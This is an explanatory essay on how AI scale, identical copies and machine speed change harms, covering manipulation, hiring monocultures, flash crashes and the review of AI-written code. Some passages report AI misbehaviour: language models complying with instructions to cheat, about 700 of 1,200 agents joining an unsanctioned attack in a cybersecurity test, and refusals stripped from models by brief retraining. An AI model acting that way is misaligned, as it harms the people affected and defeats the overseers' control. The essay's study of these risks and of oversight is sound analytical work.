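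Benn and Lazar don't think manipulation gravely wrongs the people it affects if it was unlikely to work on them. They hold that manipulation is wrong partly because it undermines someone's autonomy and partly because it is disrespectful, and that an attempt shows less disrespect when it is unlikely to work. They argue that a failed attempt can't be very much less serious than a successful one with the same odds. If a successful attempt that was unlikely to work were as serious as a successful one that was almost certain to work, then an unlikely attempt that failed would be nearly as serious as an almost certain one that succeeded, which they find implausible.

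One could object that a man who fires a single bullet into a huge crowd puts each person at very little risk, yet whoever he hits has as strong a complaint as if he had aimed at her. An operator who expects to change 100,000 minds is in a similar position, since the only unknown is whose minds they will be. Benn and Lazar could answer that a bullet does terrible damage, whereas a voter who switches sides loses very little, because a single vote almost never decides an election. This answer is reasonable for elections and most shopping, but less reassuring when the system is selling high-interest loans. Benn and Lazar expect advertising to have less effect on such serious decisions, but some people would still take the loan.

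They think stochastic manipulation is wrong mainly because it lets a few people steer whole populations without being accountable to them, and because it makes citizens suspicious of one another. The suspicion does damage even if the manipulation doesn't work. They compare it to living in a country where some of the people may be robots that a hidden controller can reprogram at any time. People there could start doubting that others meant what they said without knowing how many robots there were, or whether there were any.

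Scale does seem to add a reason why manipulation is wrong. Someone who can reliably manipulate one percent of the electorate has a great deal of power over the public, unlike someone who manipulates a neighbour. People made the same complaint about newspaper owners, so the reason is familiar. It is new only as an objection to conversation, just as overuse of a shared resource was once new as an objection to mail.

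Sceptics also argue that rival persuaders cancel each other out. If two parties with equally good systems each win over 100,000 of the other's voters, the election result stays the same. But the other harms remain, because both parties fill the same channels with messages, make people more suspicious of strangers, and say things in private that nobody can check.

Competition between parties also doesn't limit the company that supplies them both. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI developers could tilt the contest between parties by deciding which positions their models will and won't argue for. Developers also have much less trouble reaching people, because hundreds of millions already use chatbots every week, sometimes to talk about politics. A newspaper owner with that many readers would have had similar power, but his opponents could at least have bought a copy and seen what he was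 telling people.

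## What changes when work is delegated to copies instead of to different people?

Differences between workers can be a nuisance to their employer, as when a campaign's canvassers go off script, but they also protect the people the workers deal with. An applicant who annoys one recruiter may get on well with the next, and a clerk whose boss wants a document forged may refuse. Copies of one AI system share the same dispositions, so some of this protection may disappear when they take over. Twenty copies could treat applicants in ways that twenty human recruiters never would, even if they handled the same number of applications at the same pace.

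### The same decision everywhere

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) imagine a hiring manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. The rule is silly and will probably make her miss some good staff, but they don't think it wrongs an applicant wearing white ones. On their account, a decision is arbitrary when it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly, and employers don't owe it to applicants to pursue their own aims efficiently. She might wrong applicants if she had advertised other criteria and they had relied on her word, and she certainly would if she turned them away because of their race, but the wrong would then be the broken promise or the discrimination rather than the arbitrariness.

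Machine-learning systems can pick up arbitrary rules by accident. If the few graduates of one college in a hiring model's training data were bad employees, the model might learn to reject everyone from that college. A good candidate from the college can apply elsewhere if only one firm uses the model, but if every firm uses it, she can't find work anywhere in the sector. Creel and Hellman think that shutting someone out so widely needs a justification, because it limits what she can do with her life, and that an arbitrary rule has none. They add that even a rule that does help employers may not be justified.

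The number of people rejected everywhere depends heavily on whether firms make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,024 well-qualified people each apply to the same ten firms, and each firm wrongly rejects half of them, for a total of 5,120 wrongful rejections. If the firms make their mistakes independently, each applicant has a one in 1,024 chance of being rejected everywhere, so on average this happens to one person. If all ten firms use the same system and it makes the same mistakes each time, there are still 5,120 wrongful rejections, but 512 people are rejected everywhere.

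An inspector who checked one firm at a time would see no difference between the two cases. The second case has no more applications or mistakes than the first, so the difference comes from copying, not scale. This is a new type of effect, and it gives the 512 a complaint that no single rejection would have given them.

Trade unionists made much the same complaint about the blacklists that employers used to circulate. Employers had to conspire to blacklist someone, whereas firms that buy the same software can exclude a person everywhere without intending or knowing it.

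If five of the ten firms share a system and the other five decide independently, 16 people fail everywhere. Each additional firm that adopts the shared system doubles that number, which reaches 512 when all ten use it. Creel and Hellman accept that exclusion is less serious when only one or two employers use a tool, or when less is at stake than a job or a loan. They don't say how many employers must use a tool before the exclusion needs justifying.

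Breaking up a dominant supplier might not help, they argue, because rival firms often train their models on the same data. They prefer randomization. A developer can often build several models that are about equally accurate but wrongly reject different people, so that one rejects Alice and another rejects Juan. If the software picks one of these models at random for each decision, Alice and Juan will both pass the screening at some firms, and employers will lose little or nothing.

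### How alike are real systems?

In practice, employers use various products and set them up differently, so their mistakes fall between the two extremes. The best evidence from real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about four million applications to 156 employers that used the same supplier, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as their willingness to take risks, and a model then recommended some of them. The researchers treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection, since employers with thousands of applicants rarely look at those who weren't recommended.

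Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so independent decisions at that rate would have left about 0.02% of these applicants without a recommendation. This comparison is rough because some positions were harder to get than others, but the researchers also found that more people were rejected for every position they applied for than chance would produce. They found no such excess in an earlier study that sent 83,000 test applications to 108 large American companies.

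Only part of this comes from employers sharing a model. Forty-two of the models screened applicants for more than one company, and most positions had their own model. Pymetrics also kept each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so someone who played badly one evening was judged on those results by every employer they applied to in that period. Ten human recruiters might well have agreed too if they had all read the same bad reference.

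The exclusion was also less complete than in the ten-firm example. When the researchers ran all the applicants through every model, every applicant got at least one recommendation. But applicants would have needed to send 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Employers may not fully solve the problem by using language models from different companies, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more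 accurate models, even those from different companies.

Some agreement on wrong answers is natural, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But this agreement could still matter a great deal for job applicants. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got none.

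A similar result for forecasting is less impressive than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. But any two sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens, so the errors of independent human experts would probably also have been highly correlated.

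Agreement may also mean the models are getting better. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten models from different companies to choose between pairs of invented job candidates. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. Coin tosses would have excluded about 1%. The models excluded 5.6% when trained only to predict text, and 17.3% after the further training companies use to make them helpful.

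Most of this increase happened because the trained models agreed more about who had the better skills and experience. If they were right, a candidate who lost every time may simply have been weaker, and the agreement is not a problem. The ten-firm example assumes that every rejection is a mistake, but in real hiring it is hard to know which ones are. Not all of the agreement was about merit, however. After the further training, eight of the ten models became less likely to choose older candidates, and the trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates compared with 14.5% of younger ones.

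Mistakes are easier to identify when a task has a right answer, such as recognising a spoken number. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems that do such tasks. On one set of recordings, three speech services had error rates of about 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed together on 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. Switching to another service might therefore not help a person with an unusual voice.

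But the same researchers also looked at diagnoses of skin conditions and found that dermatologists' successes and failures coincided even more than the models' did. People who train the same way and read the same textbooks can make the same mistakes, so replacing them with machines doesn't always reduce variety.

It is hard to predict how similar systems' mistakes will be from the way the systems are built. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found that systems trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often. They expected the same of systems built on a shared foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, but the results were mixed. In their tests with photographs, the systems that shared no foundation model had the most similar failures.

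### Rejections and jobs

The ten-firm example counts rejections, but applicants mostly care about whether they end up with a job. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the number of people rejected by every firm can change without changing the number who end up with a job. Suppose each firm has 50 vacancies, making 500 jobs for 1,024 people. Then 524 people will be left without a job whether or not the firms' mistakes coincide. If the mistakes are independent, 1,023 people pass at least one firm's screening and compete for the 500 jobs, compared with 512 if the mistakes are identical.

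Hedden and Raghavan also point out that one rejection needn't lead to another, even if every firm ranks applicants in the same order, because the first firm hires the top applicant and the next firm hires the runner-up. They also don't accept that people whom the software screens out never had a chance, since even a team that misses the playoffs had a chance of winning the championship when the season began.

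Some of the simulations by Kim and colleagues support this view. When every firm used the same model, the applicants who got jobs were happier with them because the same people received several offers and could pick the best. The shared model also reduced the advantage of having time to apply everywhere. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used one model.

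But the firms did worse, because they were less likely to hire the best applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, had already shown that firms can make worse choices overall by adopting a shared algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any of them would have used alone. Hedden and Raghavan consider this a better objection to shared algorithms than exclusion. Several different algorithms together contain more information than one, just as independent opinions are better evidence than repeated ones. In theory, a single system could combine them all without losing any of it, but Hedden and Raghavan aren't sure this is practical.

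Their argument is a good reply to the claim that copying puts more people out of work, but it doesn't fully address the harm to the 512 people who fail when the firms make identical mistakes. Suppose the jobs last a year and the firms then hire again. If the firms' mistakes are independent, only one person is certain to fail every time, and the other 1,023 have some chance of being hired each year. If the mistakes are identical, the same 512 people fail every year. Ten years without work are far worse for one person than one year is for each of ten people.

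Hedden and Raghavan could reply that a shared algorithm can change, since firms regularly experiment with their software. This would help if the changes reached the people whom the old version failed, but Toups and colleagues found that they mostly didn't. When a commercial system improved, only 10% of the improvements were on cases that the other systems also got wrong, although those cases made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected.

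A shared system has one clear advantage. If it discriminates, a regulator can find the fault in one place and order the supplier to correct it everywhere, much as Sumner stopped 64 copies of Claude from writing placeholders. With many different systems, a regulator might struggle even to work out why members of some group weren't getting jobs.

### People who might refuse

Anyone who delegates dishonest work to people has to find people willing to do it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., Nature, 2025) tested whether machines remove this obstacle. In its basic experiment, participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and set its goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. More than four in five chose a setting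 that involved at least some cheating. People cheated much less when they had to specify exactly what the machine should report for each roll.

Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions for either another person or a language model to carry out. Participants didn't consistently ask for more cheating from the models than from people. But when the instructions were to cheat as much as possible, the models complied in most cases, while only about a quarter to two-fifths of the human agents did, depending on the task. Explicitly banning cheating in the particular task made the models comply less with requests to cheat, but usually didn't stop them altogether. General reminders to behave ethically worked less well.

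These experiments show that a human agent's conscience can be an obstacle even when the lie is trivial. The person giving the orders also can't tell in advance which agents will object. The experiments don't show that a current AI agent would help with a serious crime, because the stakes were small and the models are now old.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to the seizure of political power. Nobody has ever been able to take over a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt collapses. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within days. The paper warns that sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of these soldiers and officials, so a small group would no longer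 need their consent. This is a prediction about systems more capable than those of 2025, and robots can't yet replace soldiers in occupying buildings.

Delegating to copies would also make secrecy easier. Suppose a plot needs a thousand helpers, each of whom has a 1% chance of reporting it. On average, ten of them will. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is about one in 23,000. Now suppose the helpers are copies of one AI system, and there is a 1% chance that the system is disposed to report such plots. The average number of reports is still ten, but the chance of no reports is 99%. As with the job applicants, copying doesn't change the average but makes the extreme outcome far more likely.

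A disposition to refuse can be copied too. If developers train a system never to help with a coup, every copy will refuse, and the plotters can't look for a more cooperative one. People vary, so someone recruiting them can often find one who will help. If one person in twenty would forge a document for money, someone who asks sixty people has about a 95% chance of finding a forger. Human variety is a poor defence against crimes that need only one or two helpers, though it is a good one against crimes that need many.

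Developers have had some success at building restraint into every copy of a model. Lazar calls it a significant achievement that language models can more or less be trusted not to produce harmful content over billions of responses. He also suggests that people could instruct agents to check back when unsure. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and outsiders to check the systems for secret loyalties.

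A refusal built into every copy of a model protects the public only as long as the people who control the model want to keep it. Lazar notes that researchers found it easy to remove such refusals from even the most capable models of the time with a little further training. A general who wants to use his army against parliament has to win over many officers and soldiers, any of whom may change their minds, whereas someone who controls an AI model has to retrain it only once. Copying also spreads a developer's mistakes about what the model should refuse, so every copy may obstruct legitimate orders or every copy may obey bad ones.

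Still, copies with the same dispositions do not always act alike. According to METR, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents joined an unsanctioned attack during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Agents built on the same model can receive different information and instructions, and a language model's output varies partly by chance, so copies may share something closer to a probability of taking an action than a decision to take it.

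This is only slightly reassuring. If each of 1,200 agents has a 1% chance of starting an attack, at least one almost certainly will. An agent that stays out of an attack hasn't necessarily refused to take part, since it may never have had the opportunity. Once some agents have joined, others may follow their example, as people do in a riot. So differences between copies don't provide the protection that differences between consciences do unless some of the agents object and can stop the others or raise the alarm.

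### Who answers for the copies?

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computers, since a faulty program is usually the work of many programmers, managers and suppliers.

Delegating to copies can make it harder to spread the blame. Clerks who mislead a bank's customers can blame their managers or one another, but a bank that uses copies of an AI agent has no one to share the blame with, like the programmer who stole half a cent at a time.

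The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) thought that learning machines create a different problem, which he called the responsibility gap. We normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could understand and control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have foreseen. Matthias argued that blaming either of them would then be unfair, and the machine isn't the sort of thing that can be blamed, so nobody would be responsible.

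The usual answer is that whoever delegates the work remains responsible for it. Employers are already liable for much of what their employees do at work, even though employees learn and are often unpredictable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected that defence.

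This answer settles who should pay, but a company can owe compensation without being to blame. Often the company is also to blame, because even if it couldn't foresee what an agent would do, it could foresee that the agent might do something harmful, and it decided to use the agent anyway. Similarly, the participants who told a machine to aim for profit never told it to lie, but most of them presumably knew what they were asking for.

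Keeping the delegator responsible works less well for the ten firms. Each can accept full responsibility for its own rejections and still deny that it has wronged anyone, because on Creel and Hellman's view a single arbitrary rejection isn't a wrong. But the firms can't claim, as Parfit's torturers can, that their own contribution made no noticeable difference. If even one firm had accepted an applicant, she would not have been rejected everywhere, so every rejection was decisive, although no firm had any way of knowing what the other nine had done.

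If the firms all bought the same software, the supplier could have known about the pattern, and it seems fair to give it some duty to check. If they used similar models from ten suppliers, only someone with access to all the results could have noticed it. New York City already requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but audits of one firm at a time, however frequent, can't detect mistakes that coincide. Bone and colleagues therefore want regulators to run standard tests that measure how closely different firms' biases match, which would be a new sort of rule.

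### How many agents did it?

Copying also makes it unclear how many agents there are. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein note that AI agents have no bodies to count, and can copy themselves, split up and disappear. A customer may think they are dealing with one agent when several instances of different models are working together. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein distinguish two kinds of identification the law might need. "Thin" identification connects each action to a person or company who can answer for it. "Thick" identification divides AI systems into separate units with stable goals of their own, so that the law could influence the systems directly through incentives. They propose that AI agents should act through a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI.

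Thin identification is enough to support the usual answer to Matthias, because it lets a victim find out whom to sue. Thick identification matters only if owners who are held responsible still lack enough control over what their agents do. Its value also depends on AI systems responding to incentives as people and companies do, which is more speculative.

For many purposes, the law may not need a single correct count. Suppose a bank runs 10,000 copies of a sales agent, and each misleads one customer in the same way. For compensation, there are 10,000 victims. Preventing a recurrence means looking for one fault in one model, because switching off a single copy would leave 9,999 others saying the same thing. In judging how badly the bank behaved, the number of copies matters less than what its managers knew when they decided to use the system and how long they left it running after the first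 complaints.

Copying also changes what a court can infer from the number of offences. If 10,000 human salespeople told their customers the same lie, a judge could reasonably conclude that somebody had instructed them to. If 10,000 copies of one system tell that lie, there may have been no instruction, because a single unnoticed fault would produce the same pattern.

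## What changes when machines act faster than people can intervene?

Switching off 10,000 copies of a faulty AI agent does not help if they have already done the damage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people may lose control of a machine simply because they are slow. For example, a car with working brakes may hit a wall before the driver can see the danger and press the pedal.

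Wiener accepted that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they built, but he doubted that they would always understand it in time. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense the position of his body. The operator may likewise have a working off switch and not know when to use it. Wiener also cited the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. If the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to interrupt it, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

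Arthur Samuel of IBM replied to Wiener in the same journal that September. He had written a checkers program of the kind Wiener cited as able to beat its own programmer. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from the programmer's rules. Years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel still wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

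Samuel's point that machines have no will doesn't answer Wiener's point that people may react too slowly to stop them. A car has no will, but it can hit a wall before its driver reacts. The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" also does exactly what the apprentice told it to do. A machine that only follows instructions will keep following bad ones until somebody stops it.

### Harm time and response time

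Wiener's argument depends on comparing two lengths of time. Harm time runs from the moment a system starts to go wrong until the harm is complete and nobody can undo it. Response time is how long people need to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the system.

Suppose a fraudster has altered a company's records, and an AI agent is about to send 1,200 payments to the wrong accounts. The bank can't recover the payments once they are sent. An employee needs ten minutes to stop the agent: six to notice the problem, three to rule out a false alarm and one to shut it down.

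| Payments per minute | Harm time | Payments lost | Payments saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 hours | 10 | 1,190 |
| 2 | 10 hours | 20 | 1,180 |
| 30 | 40 minutes | 300 | 900 |
| 60 | 20 minutes | 600 | 600 |
| 120 | 10 minutes | 1,200 | 0 |
| 240 | 5 minutes | 1,200 | 0 |

If the agent sends two payments a minute instead of one, the employee can still save almost all the money. Losses double each time the speed doubles, until at 120 payments a minute the employee saves nothing and watching the agent is useless. Any speed beyond that does no further damage.

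The change is more abrupt when the harm happens all at once. If a pump is filling a tank that bursts at 1,200 litres, an operator with the same ten-minute response time can prevent the accident at any rate below 120 litres a minute. If the rate doubles from 30 litres a minute to 60, the operator can still prevent it. If the rate doubles twice more, to 240, the tank bursts five minutes before the operator can turn off the pump.

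In practice the boundary is less exact, because the time an employee takes to notice a fault may vary from a minute to an hour. Even a slow machine can cause harm before its owner knows to intervene. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that bankrupts its owner because he learns six months too late that nobody wants the bottles.

Training and better alarms can shorten a company's response time, but only so much. Hiring more reviewers helps clear a backlog, but it does little to prevent a harm that takes half a second, because ten people react no faster than the quickest of them. People can't effectively supervise such an act while it happens, even with more money and staff.

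### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets provide the best evidence, because exchanges record trades to a fraction of a second. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly, according to a report by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate American securities and futures markets.

A large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The program tied its selling rate to recent trading volume, without regard to price or time. The investor had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, partly by hand. This time the program sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes, according to passages of the report quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

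High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in about 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Duffy (2010), representing the company that runs the futures exchange, told the US Senate that the price then fell 12.75 points in roughly half a second.

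At that point an automatic safeguard paused the futures market for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Futures prices stopped falling, then recovered. The exchange's owner, CME Group, points out that the share market had no such safeguard and kept falling. CME has an interest in praising its own system, and one episode can't show that the pause caused the recovery, but the timing supports its account.

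A five-second pause in trading is too short for people to work out why a market is collapsing. The pause probably helped by giving buyers, including automated ones, time to place new orders, so it is poor evidence that human judgement saved the market.

The fastest traders' share of the blame is also uncertain. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records, found that these traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. Their speed may have worsened the fall without starting it, as in Maner's 1986 example.

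### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

People had much longer to respond when the trading firm Knight Capital lost control of its software on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician had updated only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A new type of customer order activated the program, which, because of a change made in 2005, no longer stopped when it had bought or sold enough.

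Knight received 212 of these customer orders. In trying to fill them, it made about four million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up losing more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the fault continued. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

A person could have switched the system off in far less than 45 minutes, but Knight's staff spent the time looking for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

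In the hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the old program, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff could see a huge position building up on their monitoring screen, but the screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the limits that applied and lagged when trading was heavy. Like Wiener's ataxia patient, Knight's staff could act but lacked the information they needed.

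The server was following its instructions, much as Samuel had said machines do. Bad alarms and a lack of procedures slowed the response, and the server's speed made every minute of delay extremely expensive. The SEC wrote that such speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

### A change below one second?

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) thought that markets behave differently once people are too slow to take part. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, they searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted an event when a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such events, or more than ten per trading day across the market.

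The sizes of events lasting more than a second closely fitted a power law, a pattern common in markets in which larger movements are rarer by a regular proportion. The fit quickly got worse when the researchers included shorter events. They placed the change at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to see that her king is in checkmate, so the team concluded that the market enters an "all-machine phase" below these times. They published a later version in a journal in 2013.

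The explanation depends on how many traders use the same strategy. In the model, traders look at the last *m* price movements, which gives them 2<sup>*m*+1</sup> possible strategies. Traders who remember nine movements have 1,024 strategies, so 200 traders will seldom use the same one. Traders who remember only three have 16, so 200 traders average more than 12 per strategy.

When strategies outnumber traders, purchases and sales mostly cancel out, and price swings grow roughly with the square root of the number of traders. When traders outnumber strategies, many traders buy or sell together, and the swings grow in direct proportion to the number of traders. A hundredfold increase in traders would then make the swings 100 times as large, instead of about ten times. Johnson and colleagues think the fastest programs fall into this second case because they have to be simple. In the model, speed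 therefore makes price swings larger by making trading decisions correlated.

This explanation is plausible, but the data don't establish it. The prices show how long each event lasted, not who was trading, and the researchers say other explanations are possible. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which compares such events in 2007–2008, 2014 and 2021, notes that human traders might also cause them. For example, one person's very large order could instantly use up all the best offers, making the price jump through several levels without any interaction between fast programs.

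The match with human reaction times is also less precise than it first appears. The paper suggests that the change comes later for spikes because traders respond less urgently to rising prices, but the data don't test this. It also suggests a link with the financial crisis, because the ten most affected shares all belonged to financial institutions. But bank shares were unusually volatile in those years, so they would probably have had more sudden movements anyway.

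One crash in the study took 25 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to intervene, whether a person or a program set it off. But many of these crashes may have done little harm, since prices can recover just as quickly.

### Limits set in advance

The circuit breakers introduced after the 1987 crash did not stop trading on 6 May 2010 because they applied only to larger falls in the whole market. Later that month, the SEC's chairman described a new rule for individual shares. If the share price of a company in the S&P 500 moved by more than 10% in five minutes, trading in that company's shares would stop for five minutes. Investment Executive reported that the rule began as a trial. Such a pause gives people a chance to respond by increasing the time it takes for harm to occur.

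Another type of rule prevents harm without waiting for a person to intervene. In November 2010 the SEC required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders once a firm exceeds limits it set in advance. Knight had not linked its trading to any firm-wide limit. The account where its unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block any orders. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

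These rules still need human judgement, but people have to exercise it before trading starts, by deciding how large a loss is tolerable and which events should cause a pause. A manager who sets these limits carelessly, or never sets them, may therefore deserve more of the blame than the employee who is watching when something goes wrong. Wiener had made a similar point about choosing a machine's purpose.

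Limits catch only the problems their designers expected. Knight had a control on its order prices, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 orders did. Encyclopedia.pub, a weaker source, reports that the rules introduced after 2010 failed to protect investors in another sudden crash in August 2015.

### Code that waits for approval

Most programmers who use AI agents face a different problem. A trade takes effect at once, whereas a programmer normally submits a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the program. As long as changes actually wait for review, writing code faster doesn't reduce the time reviewers have, but it creates a queue that the company has to decide how to handle.

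*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted in early 2025. Other things at the company were also changing, so the study's more cautious estimate of the increase associated with AI itself was 1.46 times.

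The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI systems reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%.

People now review more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviews is about nine times as large. For every 100 pull requests the company used to receive, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. It now receives 310, of which people review about 211 and leave about 99 unreviewed.

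He and colleagues found no sudden drop in the quality of the code. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, and so did the share that undid an earlier change. But a steady merge rate is weak evidence of steady quality when the company has also changed how it approves code. The share of changes that undo earlier ones is also a crude measure, because it misses undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers say they can't rule out costs of this kind. They studied one company that was unusually keen on AI, so its results may not be typical.

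The study shows that writing became faster than human review at that company, but not that human review had become impossible. Managers could have hired more reviewers or let the queue grow. They chose to send more of the work to automated reviewers, and late in the study they began approving some changes automatically.

Evidence from open-source software is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI help closed without an explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated a rate for each project so that the largest ones wouldn't dominate, and found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review. Projects that did skip reviews skipped them for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes, which suggests that reviewers were saving their attention for riskier changes.

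Review also does little good if the reviewer no longer understands the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. The paper proposes that independent auditors choose important pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If nobody could explain a piece, its development would stop until somebody could. Auditors wouldn't have to read everything the agents produce, so the audits could still work if the agents became much faster, though they would miss many individual mistakes.

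### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending and policing, but usually not agents that write ordinary business software. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, although Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't make clear how much understanding is enough. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

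A stop button assumes that someone will have time to press it. That is a reasonable assumption for many high-risk systems, however fast they are. A lender's software might refuse 10,000 applications in a second, but if staff can reverse a refusal the next morning, most applicants have at least a day before it harms them. Staff may still have too many refusals to check, but the lender can hire more people to clear the backlog.

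The Act's requirement for effective oversight is much harder to meet when a system's actions are fast and irreversible. A company could install a stop button and train someone to use it, but the harm could still happen before that person has time to press it. A sensible regulator would therefore check how quickly the harm can happen as well as whether the button works. If people can't respond in time, the company would have to slow the system down or build in limits that work without them.

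### Slower machines and faster checks

One reply to Wiener is that people choose how fast their machines run. A company can make an agent wait for approval before it sends money or deletes files, and let it work at full speed on everything else. A stock exchange can slow all its traders down. IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, though its aim is to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders, not to let people intervene.

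A trading firm that waited for a person to approve every trade, though, would lose business to firms that didn't. Johnson and colleagues mention a new transatlantic cable built to save traders five milliseconds. Speed is therefore a choice mainly for whoever makes the rules for all the firms, so this reply is partly an argument for a new rule.

Automated checks can also get faster as the systems they supervise do. The pause in the futures market began far sooner than any person could have ordered it. Anthropic's monitor goes further by checking its agents' actions before they happen. The response time that matters is then the check's, and a check can act before the harm occurs even when a person cannot. For faults that the designers anticipated, this may be safer than human supervision.

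A fixed limit works less well for faults that its designers didn't anticipate, as Knight's price control shows. An AI reviewer can look for a much wider range of problems, but one built on the same model as the agent may miss the same mistakes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review covered most of the code, but they point out that researchers have only begun to evaluate how good such reviewers are.

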